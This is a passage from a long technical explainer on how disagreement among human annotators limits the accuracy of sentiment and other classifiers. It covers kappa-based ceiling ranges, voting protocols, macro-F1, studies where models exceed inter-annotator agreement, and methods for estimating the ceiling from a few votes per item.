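The same arithmetic limits how accurate annotators can be if every tweet has a hidden true label that depends only on its text. The true labels are one possible set of answers, so they can't match a random annotator more often than the best set does. The average annotator's accuracy is therefore at most *C*. Since a tweet's largest share is never more than the square root of its agreement, that accuracy is also at most √*A*. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) reaches the √*A* limit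 differently, by assuming that an annotator is no less likely to be right on an item that another annotator got right. If two annotators match on 64% of tweets, the average annotator is right on at most 80%. This limit doesn't apply to a model, which could give the true label on every tweet but would still score at most 0.80 against the votes.

### Why Fleiss' kappa isn't enough

The range doesn't work with Fleiss' kappa by itself. To recover pairwise agreement from it, a reader also needs *pₖ*, each label's share of all votes:

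$$A = \sum_k p_k^2 + \left(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)\kappa_{\text{Fleiss}}.$$

A Fleiss' kappa of 0.4 on three equally common labels means pairwise agreement of 0.60 and a ceiling between 0.60 and 0.75. If 90% of votes are neutral and the rest split evenly between the other two labels, the same kappa means pairwise agreement of 0.89 and a ceiling of at most 0.94.

In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted benchmark items into two categories. On the Danish items, their pairwise agreement was 0.89 and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.25. Putting 0.25 into the range formula would wrongly place the ceiling between 0.63 and 0.75. The correct input is the free-marginal kappa, 0.78, which gives a range of 0.89 to 0.94.

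Label frequencies can also narrow the range. A model that always gives the most common label matches a random vote as often as that label occurs, so the ceiling is at least that label's share of the votes. In the example of 200 mostly neutral news tweets, pairwise agreement was 0.85, which alone would allow a ceiling between 0.85 and 0.92. But 90% of the votes were neutral, so a model that always answers "neutral" matches a random vote more often than two annotators match each other, and the ceiling is between 0.90 and 0.92.

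### A panel's majority is easier to predict

Most benchmarks score a model against the majority label rather than one person's vote. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) treats these as separate scoring protocols, along with a third that uses the share of annotators who chose each label, and argues that a ceiling is meaningless until the protocol is fixed.

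Suppose there are only two labels, and 60% of annotators would call a tweet positive. One random vote is positive with probability 0.60. The chance of a positive majority among three votes is

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.$$

| Votes in the panel | Ceiling on a 60/40 tweet |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.683 |
| 11 | 0.753 |
| 101 | about 0.98 |

A large panel almost always picks the label that most of the population prefers, and a model can learn which label that is. Adding votes therefore raises the ceiling towards 1, even though people disagree as much as before. The exception is a tweet on which the population is split exactly 50/50, where the ceiling stays at 0.50 for any odd panel.

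With three labels, the ceiling also depends on how the benchmark builders handle split votes. The earlier comparison of voting rules gives the chance of each gold label for the exam tweet. The ceiling is the largest of these chances divided by the chance that the tweet stays in the benchmark.

| Protocol for the exam tweet | Chance the tweet stays in | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One random vote | 100% | 0.50 |
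| Three votes, full splits become neutral | 100% | 0.50 |
| Three votes, arbitrator settles every disagreement | 100% | 0.55 |
| Three votes, arbitrator settles full splits | 100% | 0.59 |
| Three votes, full splits discarded | 82% | 0.61 |
| Five votes, tweets without a majority discarded | 72% | 0.69 |
| Three votes, only unanimous tweets kept | 16% | 0.78 |

Discarding tweets also changes the mix. Suppose half of the collected tweets are clear, meaning all annotators would label them the same way, and the other half are like the exam tweet. The ceiling is 0.75 against one random vote. It rises to 0.82 if the builders take three votes and discard full splits, and to 0.97 if they keep only unanimous tweets, because 50 of every 58 remaining tweets are then clear. A score of 0.80 would be suspiciously high against one random vote, because it exceeds the ceiling, but far below the ceiling under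 the unanimity rule.

The kappa range applies only when the gold label is one random vote, so it will often be too low for a published benchmark with majority labels. With two labels and an odd number of annotators, the ceiling against majority labels is never below the ceiling against one vote. The same is true on any single tweet with three labels and three votes, if full splits are discarded. A label with vote share *s* wins the majority with probability *s* × *s*(3 − 2*s*), and the factor *s*(3 − 2*s*) is at least as large for the leading label as for any other. The leading label's share of the remaining gold labels is therefore at least its share of the votes.

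The best answer can also change with the labeling protocol. Suppose 40% of annotators would call a tweet positive, 35% negative and 25% neutral, and the benchmark collects three votes and labels the tweet neutral when all three differ. The votes produce a positive majority 35.2% of the time, a negative majority 28.2% and a neutral majority 15.6%. All three differ the other 21% of the time, so the gold label is neutral 36.6% of the time. Neutral is therefore the highest-scoring answer, although the fewest annotators would choose it. A model trained on labels made by the same rule could learn to answer neutral on such tweets, which would raise its score without making it better at reading sentiment.

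If the benchmark asks for probabilities and scores them against the full label shares, a model can in principle match the target exactly. Inoshita uses cross-entropy for this protocol, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the labels people choose. When annotators disagree, even an exact match gets a penalty above zero. On the exam tweet, the lowest possible penalty is 1.49 bits, which a model gets by answering 50/30/20.

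### If the votes aren't independent draws

The derivation treats each vote as an independent draw from one population of annotators, the same population that supplies the test labels. If annotators confer, their agreement rises, and so does the calculated ceiling. In the Setswana dataset, the overall kappa of 0.76 gives a ceiling of 0.84 to 0.91 if annotators effectively chose among three labels. For tweets whose votes were more than a day apart, kappa was 0.65 and the ceiling is 0.77 to 0.87. Differences between batches and students conferring may each explain some of the gap.

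Careless annotators have the opposite effect, and for random clicks Renggli and colleagues give its exact size. If a fraction ρ of votes are uniformly random clicks, the ceiling *C* falls to

$$(1 - \rho)\,C + \frac{\rho}{K}.$$

If 10% of clicks are random among three labels, a ceiling of 0.80 drops to 0.753. Free-marginal kappa falls faster. It is multiplied by (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the share of random clicks, so a kappa of 0.60 drops to 0.49. Random clicks don't change the best answer for each tweet, so a model that gives it loses points only because the labels got worse. Renggli and colleagues note that real annotators more often confuse classes that are hard to tell apart, so assuming random clicks gives only a first approximation for tweets.

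The population assumption failed for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the dataset's builders searched the internet for images of each class, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove the mislabelled ones. For a later dataset, CIFAR-10H, other researchers asked people to name the class of each shrunken test image and collected 47 to 63 votes per image. The voters were often unsure about images whose class the search term had already settled. The error floor calculated from their votes was higher than the error of a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition model that got only 0.05% of a two-class version of the test wrong.

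The model could score above the limit estimated from the CIFAR-10H votes because those votes measured the uncertainty of people looking at blurry pictures, while the gold labels came from a process with less uncertainty. A tweet benchmark would have the same problem if its gold labels came from the writers' emoticons and its agreement figure came from strangers who labeled the tweets.

### If the model sees something besides the text

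The earlier proof that the ceiling can't be below pairwise agreement also assumes that the annotators and the model have the same information. Suppose the invented tweet "great, thanks a lot" appears equally often in two kinds of conversation, one where the writer is grateful and one where the writer is sarcastic. Annotators who can read the whole conversation always agree, so pairwise agreement is 1. A model that gets only the tweet can't score above 0.50.

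Seeing the rest of the conversation doesn't help a model if the annotators saw only the tweet, because their votes depend on the tweet alone. Extra information raises the ceiling only if it is related to the votes. Inoshita notes more generally that a model with information from outside the text doesn't disprove a ceiling, since each ceiling applies to a particular annotator population, set of guidelines, set of labels and type of input.

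The test labels are the most direct extra information a model can have. A model that scores above the ceiling may have trained on the test set, so Ishida et al. and Ushio et al. both suggest checking scores against the ceiling.

### If the model can tell who voted

If a model is told which annotator's vote it has to match, it can use that person's habits to predict the label. The ceiling then becomes the average, over tweets and annotators, of the probability of each person's most likely label. This is never lower than the original ceiling, because the model can always ignore the annotator's identity. Suppose every annotator would repeat their own label for the exam tweet 90% of the time. A model that has learned the annotators' habits could then score 0.90 on that tweet, where a model without annotator identities can't pass 0.50.

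Annotators seem to be more consistent with themselves than with each other. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* found that, on tweets in 13 languages, agreement between annotators was always lower than self-agreement, except in one extra dataset with many poor annotations. Models can make use of each annotator's habits. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), all three designs that predicted each annotator's votes separately got higher F1 scores on those votes than a standard model got on majority labels, though the paper warns that the two tasks aren't directly comparable.

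A model can learn annotators' habits without being told who labelled each example. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) tests models that sort recordings of brain activity into normal and abnormal. Earlier studies had found that experts agreed on 82% to 88% of such recordings, and the researchers had expected this to limit their models' scores. On one dataset, TUAB, it did not. The researchers explain that a single team had labelled the recordings, so a model could learn that team's judgement rather than match experts in general. On a related dataset, AutoTUAB, where they expected the limit to apply, their models approached the upper end of the range.

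Many tweet datasets carry the same risk because a few people label everything. A model trained on some of the three Setswana students' labels and tested on others is predicting how those three students label tweets, so its highest possible score depends on their label shares, not those of Setswana speakers as a whole. A tweet's subject can also reveal who labelled it. If one annotator labelled all the football tweets, a model can learn to apply that person's labelling habits to tweets containing the word "goal".

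### Macro-F1 has no equally simple ceiling

The ceiling for accuracy is an average over tweets, so the best answer for one tweet doesn't depend on the others. Under macro-F1 it can, because precision and recall are calculated from totals over the whole test set.

Suppose a test set contains 9,000 tweets that every annotator labels neutral and 1,000 that 60% label neutral and 40% label negative. The benchmark scores each answer against one randomly chosen annotator's label for that tweet. The most accurate model answers "neutral" every time.

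| Answer on the 1,000 divided tweets | Accuracy | F1, neutral | F1, negative | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0 | 0.490 |
| Negative | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.571 | 0.770 |

To maximise macro-F1, the model has to give the divided tweets the label that most annotators reject. Adding 1,000 tweets that everyone labels negative changes the best answer for the divided tweets, even though their label shares stay the same.

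| Answer on the 1,000 divided tweets | Accuracy | F1, neutral | F1, negative | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.833 | 0.906 |
| Negative | 0.945 | 0.968 | 0.824 | 0.896 |

Averaging each tweet's largest label share can't give a ceiling for macro-F1, and neither can any other formula that treats tweets one at a time. Two datasets with the same kappa can also have very different best macro-F1 scores, depending on how many clear examples of the rare labels they contain.

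A researcher who knows the label shares can look for the best answers by trying different thresholds, such as answering "negative" whenever at least 35% of annotators would. Inoshita did something similar for GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled with 27 emotions and neutral, and presents the result only as a reference value. It was 0.357 for macro-F1 and 0.407 for micro-F1, which pools the counts for all labels before calculating F1. An existing classifier scored slightly below the reference on macro-F1 (0.333) but above it on micro-F1 (0.438).

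## Can a model agree with annotators more than they agree with each other?

The highest accuracy a model can reach against one random annotator is at least the rate at which two annotators agree with each other. Researchers have long treated that rate as the upper limit on a model's score, reasoning that if two people give a tweet the same label only 60% of the time, a model can't match people more often than that. The mistaken claim is still common, and a very large study of tweets seemed to support it.

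### Thirteen languages and 1.6 million tweets

In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, three researchers at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia tested the claim on more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages. Eighty-three people spent an estimated 38 person-months labelling the tweets negative, neutral or positive. The researchers had about 15% of the tweets labelled twice, either by the same person or by two different people, which showed how much annotators agreed with themselves and with each other.

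The researchers trained six classifiers for each language. Five were variants of the support vector machine, which separates classes by drawing boundaries in a space of word features. The researchers scored both the annotators and the classifiers with Krippendorff's alpha, weighted by squared distance. Five languages had only one annotator each, so there was no agreement between annotators to compare the classifier with. The results for the other eight languages follow.

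| Language | Same annotator twice | Two annotators | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.739 | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 0.757 | 0.571 | 0.528 |
| Slovenian | 0.683 | 0.485 | 0.443 |
| Bulgarian | 0.719 | 0.367 | 0.375 |
| German | 0.666 | 0.344 | 0.425 |
| Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian | 0.763 | 0.329 | 0.465 |
| Albanian | 0.447 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Spanish | 0.245 | 0.121 | 0.110 |

The classifier numbers are for the full datasets, but some classifiers did slightly better with fewer tweets. The Polish one peaked at 0.536, against agreement of 0.571, and the Slovenian one at 0.459, against 0.485. The researchers took these small gaps as evidence that agreement approximates an upper bound. The English classifier was further below agreement, but it was still improving as they added tweets.

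The Bulgarian classifier peaked at 0.378, slightly above the agreement between annotators (0.367), but that difference is well within the margin of error. The German classifier exceeded annotator agreement by more than the margin of error. Two people, A and B, had labelled over 90% of the German tweets. B was fairly consistent on repeated tweets (0.760), A was less so (0.590), and they often disagreed with each other. A classifier trained on both sets of labels can learn a compromise between them and agree with each annotator more than the annotators agree with each other.

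The large gap for Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian is weaker evidence. The agreement figure comes from 1,880 Serbian tweets, while one quite consistent annotator labelled all the Croatian and Bosnian tweets. The classifier's score and the agreement figure are therefore based on different mixes of tweets.

The researchers distrusted the low figures. They advise against using agreement to estimate what a classifier can achieve when alpha is below 0.4, because it then reflects problems with the annotation more than the difficulty of the task. This is sensible advice about data quality, but it is too convenient as a defence of the upper bound, since it excludes every language in which the classifier scored higher than the agreement between annotators. In an extra dataset of tweets about Dow Jones stocks, agreement was above the cut-off, at 0.438, and the classifier still scored 0.475. After the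 researchers had many more stock tweets labelled twice, agreement rose to 0.482, so the two figures were nearly equal.

### Twenty systems that beat agreement

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen tried to find the source of the claim that a model can't outperform the level of agreement between annotators. They collected six papers that stated it outright, some by prominent researchers, and none cited a source. A professional literature search service couldn't find one either.

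They then looked for counterexamples and found 20 systems, in six papers, whose scores were higher than the agreement between annotators. Most of the papers were about medical text. The median annotator agreement was 0.75, and the median system score, usually F1, was 0.836.

The search was for systems that beat annotator agreement, so the count of 20 doesn't show how often this happens. The comparisons also aren't all equivalent. In one of the six papers, an adjudicator set the final labels after two annotators had voted, and such labels can be easier to predict than one person's vote. Another paper was about detecting lies in court testimony, which people do only slightly better than chance. Whether a witness is lying doesn't depend on what annotators think, so a system that beats them at this task is little evidence about sentiment.

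Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results aren't noise because agreement and system scores were strongly correlated (0.81) across the 20 systems. This isn't convincing either, because they had selected systems whose scores lie between the agreement figure and 1, and that selection alone produces a positive correlation. Still, one sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no system can beat agreement, and several of the 20 look sound.

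Treating annotator agreement as the limit on a model's score can lead researchers to replace datasets that are still useful. Felix Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999, a dataset of word similarity judgements, partly because models had reached the level of annotator agreement on older datasets. They took this to mean that the older datasets could no longer measure progress. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, point out that models may still have had plenty of room to improve on them.

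### Why a model can win

Richie and colleagues simulated the simplest case they could think of. Each item is a single number *x*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two annotators label it positive or negative, each choosing "positive" with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

An item with *x* = 2 gets a positive label 88% of the time, and an item with *x* = 0 gets one 50% of the time. The two annotators each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. The researchers trained a logistic regression, which has the same form as the annotators' rule, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

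On average, the model's F1 was 0.67 against the annotators, and the annotators' F1 was 0.58 against each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators. The ceiling formula gives similar results. On this task, two annotators match on about 59% of items, and a model that always gives the more likely label matches one of them on about 67%.

The model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other because it consistently predicts the likelier label, just as always answering "positive" on the exam tweet scores higher than copying a random annotator. It learned to do this from the same erratic labels, because the random choices mostly cancel out across 1,000 of them.

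The two simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could also be one person labelling everything twice. This means self-agreement doesn't limit a model's score either, because the model can match a person's labels more often than that person repeats them.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation less tidy in four ways:

- They gave the annotators different thresholds for "positive". This helped the model, which learned a compromise closer to each annotator than they were to each other.
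- They made the annotators more consistent, which raised agreement and left less noise for the model to avoid.
- They let the annotators use a second variable that the model couldn't see.
- They made some models choose their answers at random, in proportion to their predicted probabilities.

The model beat the annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations. In one of these, which the researchers consider realistic, the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the model lacked a minor variable. In seven of the eight combinations where the annotators won, the model answered at random. In the eighth, the annotators were highly consistent, had the same threshold, and relied heavily on the variable hidden from the model.

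The hidden variable is probably the best analogy for the 2016 tweet classifiers, which relied on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Readers recognise "great, another delay" as a complaint by using information that these classifiers mostly can't represent. Modern language models are much less limited in this way, so they should exceed annotator agreement more often. The Slovenian study found no significant difference between most of its classifiers and concluded that the choice of classifier mattered little, but nearly all of them were versions of one method and had the same limitations.

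Agreement between annotators predicts a model's score, even though it doesn't cap it. Across the 100 runs of the first simulation, the correlation between annotators' agreement and the model's F1 was 0.48. A more important reason for the link in real data is that tweets most people read the same way are easier for both people and models. A plot of scores against agreement for many datasets will show them rising together, with weak models mostly below the annotators, and this pattern is easy to mistake for a ceiling.

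### Certifying a "superhuman" classifier

Xu and colleagues instead ask whether a model gives the true label more often than people do. Their method assumes that every item has a true label that nobody can observe, and compares an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy with a lower bound on the model's.

The upper limit on the annotators' accuracy is the square root of their pairwise agreement. A more cautious version counts each annotator as agreeing perfectly with themselves, which raises the limit when there are few annotators. The lower limit on the model's accuracy is its ordinary accuracy against the aggregated labels, such as the majority vote. This lower limit assumes that when the aggregated label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. Under this method, a model counts as superhuman if its lower limit is above the annotators'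 upper limit.

They applied this to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, each labeled by three annotators. The models date from 2015 to 2020.

| | Positive or negative | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on annotators | 0.939 | 0.660 |
| Cautious limit on annotators | 0.960 | 0.790 |
| BERT-large | 0.949 | 0.555 |
| Best model tested | 0.971 | 0.591 |

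With two labels, the best model, StructBERT, was above both limits. But with only 1,821 test sentences, the method could give at most 62% confidence that the lead was real. BERT-large was above only the lower limit, and the method gave no confidence in its lead. With five labels, no model reached either limit, but a model whose floor is below a limit could still be better or worse than people.

The assumption about wrong labels is hard to accept for a model trained on people's votes. Suppose a large panel labels tweets positive or negative. Everybody gives the true label on 80% of the tweets, and the other 20% are sarcastic in a way that only 40% of people notice. Pairwise agreement is 0.904, so the upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy is 0.951. A model that reproduces the majority label scores 1.00 against it and counts as superhuman under the method. But it misses every sarcastic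 tweet, so it is right 80% of the time, while the average annotator is right 88% of the time.

Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on two artificial tasks, naming the most common colour or shape in an image, and they held. They recommend collecting a few true labels to check the assumptions on other tasks, but such labels are usually unavailable for tweets. If there is no hidden truth, the method mostly measures how well a model predicts the panel's favourite label. That gets easier as the panel grows, while the limit on annotators stays roughly the same.

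### Comparing a model with the person it would replace

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test, the alt-test, for researchers deciding whether a language model can replace a human annotator. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the model better matches the remaining annotators, so it needs no true label.

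Suppose five people vote on the exam tweet, three for positive, one for neutral and one for negative, and the model answers "positive". If we leave out the neutral voter, the model agrees with three of the remaining four people and the neutral voter agrees with none. If we instead leave out one of the positive voters, the model and that voter each agree with two of the remaining four, and the tie counts in favour of both.

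Across all items, this gives two proportions for each annotator: how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. The model beats that annotator if its proportion is significantly higher than the person's proportion minus a margin, which allows for models being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts. They correct for testing several annotators at once, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them. The test needs at least three annotators and roughly 50 to 150 items, depending on the task and margin.

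Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority label does at least as well as every annotator on every item when both are scored against the remaining annotators. If the left-out annotator chose the majority label, the two tie. Otherwise, leaving that annotator out removes a vote from their label and none from the majority label, so the model scores higher.

They tried six language models on ten datasets, and on nine at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Two tasks used CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews labelled by ten crowdworkers. When the models judged the sentiment towards four aspects of the restaurant, five of the six passed, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each beat nine of the ten people. When they inferred the star rating, all six passed. On other tasks, such as comparing two chatbot conversations, none passed without examples in the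 prompt.

Passing the alt-test doesn't establish that the model agrees with people more than they agree with each other, because the margin lets a slightly worse model through. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to that test, gives a more direct answer. It draws three human votes for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the two panels. It repeats this on many resampled sets of items, and the model passes if it is very unlikely to increase disagreement by more than 10%. Unlike the alt-test, this works when different people labelled different items, as is usual in crowdsourced tweet datasets.

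The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though only three of the models took every kind of input. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, and in 49 of those 71 the mixed panel had higher agreement than the human one. With the best prompt for each model, 95 pairings passed. All 11 models tested on the restaurant reviews passed, raising the panel's alpha from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79.

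Those figures understate how well the models matched people, because replacing one person on a panel of three leaves one human pair and two pairs of a human and a model. To raise the panel's agreement from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79, a model must agree with each person at roughly 0.80 to 0.83. So on these reviews, even small models agreed with the annotators clearly more than the annotators agreed with each other.

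The answer depends a lot on the task. Every model fell short on a loneliness dataset, where people agreed at 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61. Every model also fell short on a persuasion dataset, where human agreement was 0.31. On moral judgements, some models raised agreement from 0.38 to as much as 0.45.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when agreement is below 0.1. They also warn that the test can't detect errors the model shares with people, so the model that misses sarcasm in the earlier example would pass. A model can also pass by agreeing with the larger group of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of annotators. Only one still passed when the researchers ran the test separately in each of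 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### What agreement does limit

Low agreement limits scores, but less than people often claim. For accuracy against one random vote, the limit depends on the square root of free-marginal kappa, so a model's accuracy can exceed the pairwise agreement between annotators. The Slovenian study is a good test of this because most of its tweets had a single vote as the gold label and the researchers also published plain accuracy. The last column below shows the highest possible ceiling, calculated from the agreement in the second column.

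| Language | Two annotators match | Classifier's accuracy | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.675 | 0.639 | 0.81 |
| Polish | 0.614 | 0.626 | 0.77 |
| Slovenian | 0.597 | 0.538 | 0.75 |
| Bulgarian | 0.510 | 0.545 | 0.68 |
| German | 0.497 | 0.610 | 0.66 |
| Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian | 0.497 | 0.559 | 0.66 |
| Spanish | 0.451 | 0.531 | 0.61 |
| Albanian | 0.401 | 0.460 | 0.55 |

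The classifier's accuracy was higher than the annotators' agreement in six of the eight languages, but it never passed the highest possible ceiling. In Spanish and Albanian, about 49% of the labels in each were positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have scored higher than the annotators' agreement.

On Polish tweets, the classifier matched the gold label slightly more often than two annotators matched each other, but it scored lower than the annotators on alpha with squared distances. That metric heavily penalizes confusing positive with negative, which the classifier did on 11% of tweets and annotators did on only 6%. Part of the original support for the upper bound therefore came from the choice of metric and from classifiers that made more extreme mistakes than people do.

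The last column assumes that the model can't tell who labelled a tweet, which is doubtful here because one person produced over 95% of the Spanish labels. The Polish classifier had already scored higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, and if the assumption holds, it could still have gained as much as 14 points.

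## How can the ceiling be estimated from three to five votes per tweet?

Pairwise agreement narrows the ceiling against one random annotator to a range, which for the McGill tweets runs from 0.62 to 0.80. A researcher who has the individual votes should be able to do better. The obvious method is to treat the votes on each tweet as if they were its label shares. If four of five people chose "neutral", the tweet's largest share is 0.8, and the average of this number over all the tweets is a naive estimate of the ceiling. The vote counts from Kenyon-Dean and colleagues give

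$$\frac{2{,}415 \times 1 + 2{,}090 \times 0.8 + 1{,}968 \times 0.6 + 553 \times 0.4}{7{,}026} = 0.78.$$

That is almost the top of the range, and the ceiling can be that high only if the tweets are all about equally hard. The McGill tweets don't seem to be. If every tweet had a leading label with 78% support, about 41% of them would have exactly four matching votes, but only 30% do.

### Why the naive estimate is too high

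The naive estimate uses the same votes to pick the winning label and to measure its support. Suppose the population is split 50/50 between positive and negative on some tweet, so that no model can match a random annotator more than half the time. Three voters can't split evenly. All three agree a quarter of the time, which gives a largest share of 1, and otherwise they vote two to one, which gives two thirds. The average is

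$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.75,$$

although the true value is 0.50. Whichever label happens to get an extra vote becomes the winner, and the extra vote then counts as evidence of its popularity.

The table gives the average naive estimate for tweets with two possible labels.

| Share of people who prefer the leading label | 3 votes | 5 votes | 20 votes | 50 votes |
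|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With three votes, an evenly split tweet and a 70/30 tweet look nearly the same. Collecting more tweets doesn't help, because the error has the same sign on every tweet, so it doesn't cancel out.

The naive estimate is never too low on average, whatever the number of labels. The share of votes for the truly most popular label is right on average, and the winning label's share is at least as large in every panel. For two labels, Ushio and colleagues also worked out how fast the error shrinks. If a share *q* of the population prefers the leading label and *m* people vote, the naive estimate is too high by at most

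$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)\,m},$$

which is 0.11/*m* for a 90/10 tweet and 0.53/*m* for a 70/30 tweet. The formula breaks down at 50/50, where the error shrinks only with the square root of *m*, so ten times as many votes cut it by a factor of about three.

They also derived a version that needs only an upper limit on the error floor, such as the error rate of the best existing model. For the two-class version of the CIFAR-10H photographs, with about 50 votes each and a model that is almost never wrong, it guarantees that the naive estimate is off by less than 0.003. For a typical tweet benchmark, with five votes per tweet and a best model that is wrong 30% of the time, it guarantees only that the estimate is off by less than 0.56, which is useless because an error floor for two labels can't be higher than 0.50.

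### Holding out a vote

The simplest remedy is to keep the vote being checked out of the majority label it is checked against. With five votes, this means setting one aside, finding the most common label among the other four, with ties broken at random, and checking whether the fifth vote matches it. The estimate is the average result after repeating this for each vote on every tweet.

The held-out estimate is too low on average. If the most common label among the four votes is also the most common in the population, a fifth person matches it at the ceiling rate for that tweet, and otherwise less often. So if the votes are independent and there are enough tweets for random errors to average out, the ceiling is between the held-out estimate and the naive one.

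For the McGill tweets, the held-out estimate is between 0.67 and 0.75, because the published counts don't separate 3–2 splits from 3–1–1 splits. The ceiling is therefore between 0.67 and 0.78, somewhat narrower than the range from pairwise agreement.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example because its dataset has complete vote patterns. Five people judged whether one sentence follows from the other in each of 225 pairs.

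| Votes | Sentence pairs | Naive estimate | Held-out estimate | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0–0 | 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1–0 | 68 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3–2–0 | 39 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3–1–1 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2–2–1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| All | 225 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Pairwise agreement alone would put the ceiling between 0.73 and 0.85, and the held-out votes raise the lower end to 0.78. One model that Riedler and colleagues tested scored 0.914 on these pairs. This is consistent with the estimate because they scored it against the majority label, which is easier to predict than one person's vote.

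With only three votes per tweet, holding one out and predicting it from the other two gives exactly the pairwise agreement. If the other two votes agree, the prediction is their shared label, and if they differ, one of their labels is picked at random. Both cases are equivalent to copying one of the two votes at random.

### A hundred votes per item

Researchers can also avoid most of the problem by collecting far more votes on some items. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) did this for the same task, natural language inference, in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new votes on each of 4,645 items from three existing benchmarks. From two of them, SNLI and MNLI, they chose 3,113 items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed.

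They wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement to check the workers. They tested them on items where more than 95% of 50 people had given the same answer. New workers had to get five of these right to start. After that, one in ten items was a test item, and anyone who scored below 75% on those lost access. For SNLI and MNLI, about 40% of applicants failed the entry test and the later checks removed 14%. The collection took a month. Workers earned up to 50 cents for ten items, so the 464,500 votes cost at most about $23,000 in pay.

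The majority of 100 people differed from the original majority of five on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the original five thought it did, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said it might or might not be true. Some of these reversals are expected because the items chosen were those with the closest votes. But if only 7% of people would give an answer, three out of five would give it only about once in 300 tries, so the old and new annotators may also have understood the task differently.

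People can also disagree on items whose original votes were unanimous. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new votes on each of 100 SNLI items where all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy, a measure of disagreement that is zero when everybody agrees, was 0.31, against 0.80 for items with a three-vote majority. An entropy of 0.31 is roughly what an item has when 5 to 10% of people choose a second label. The naive estimate counts every unanimous item as 1.

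A benchmark builder who wants a ceiling should collect many votes on a random sample of items. Nie and colleagues selected low-agreement items, and an average over those is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark. The extra voters also need to come from the same population as the original ones and follow the same instructions.

### Estimating the error floor directly

Ishida and colleagues estimate the error floor for two labels by averaging each item's smaller label share. If the shares are exact, the estimate is right on average, and with 95% probability it is within

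$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{8n}}$$

of the truth for *n* items, which is 0.048 for 200 items and 0.021 for 1,000. If the shares come from a few votes, this is just the naive estimate again, with the same error.

They also found a correction that removes the error completely, but it requires knowing which label most people prefer for each item. Suppose 70% of people would label a tweet positive and 30% negative. A builder who knew that most people prefer "positive" could record the share of positive votes in each panel, even in panels where "negative" won. That share averages 0.70 regardless of panel size. Nobody has this information for real tweets. The closest substitute is another group of annotators, and using one again means holding out votes.

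Ishida and colleagues collected many votes per image for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and estimated that the lowest possible error rate on a two-label version of the task was 3.48%. A standard image classifier had an error rate of 3.85% when scored against randomly drawn votes, so it had little room to improve.

Ushio and colleagues deal with a different situation, where each item has one real vote and also a score that is related to the label shares but distorted. For tweets, the score could be a language model's stated probability that a reader would call the tweet positive. Their procedure has three steps:

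1. Sort the tweets by score.
2. Fit a curve of probabilities to the real votes, with the rule that it may never fall as the score rises. This is called isotonic calibration.
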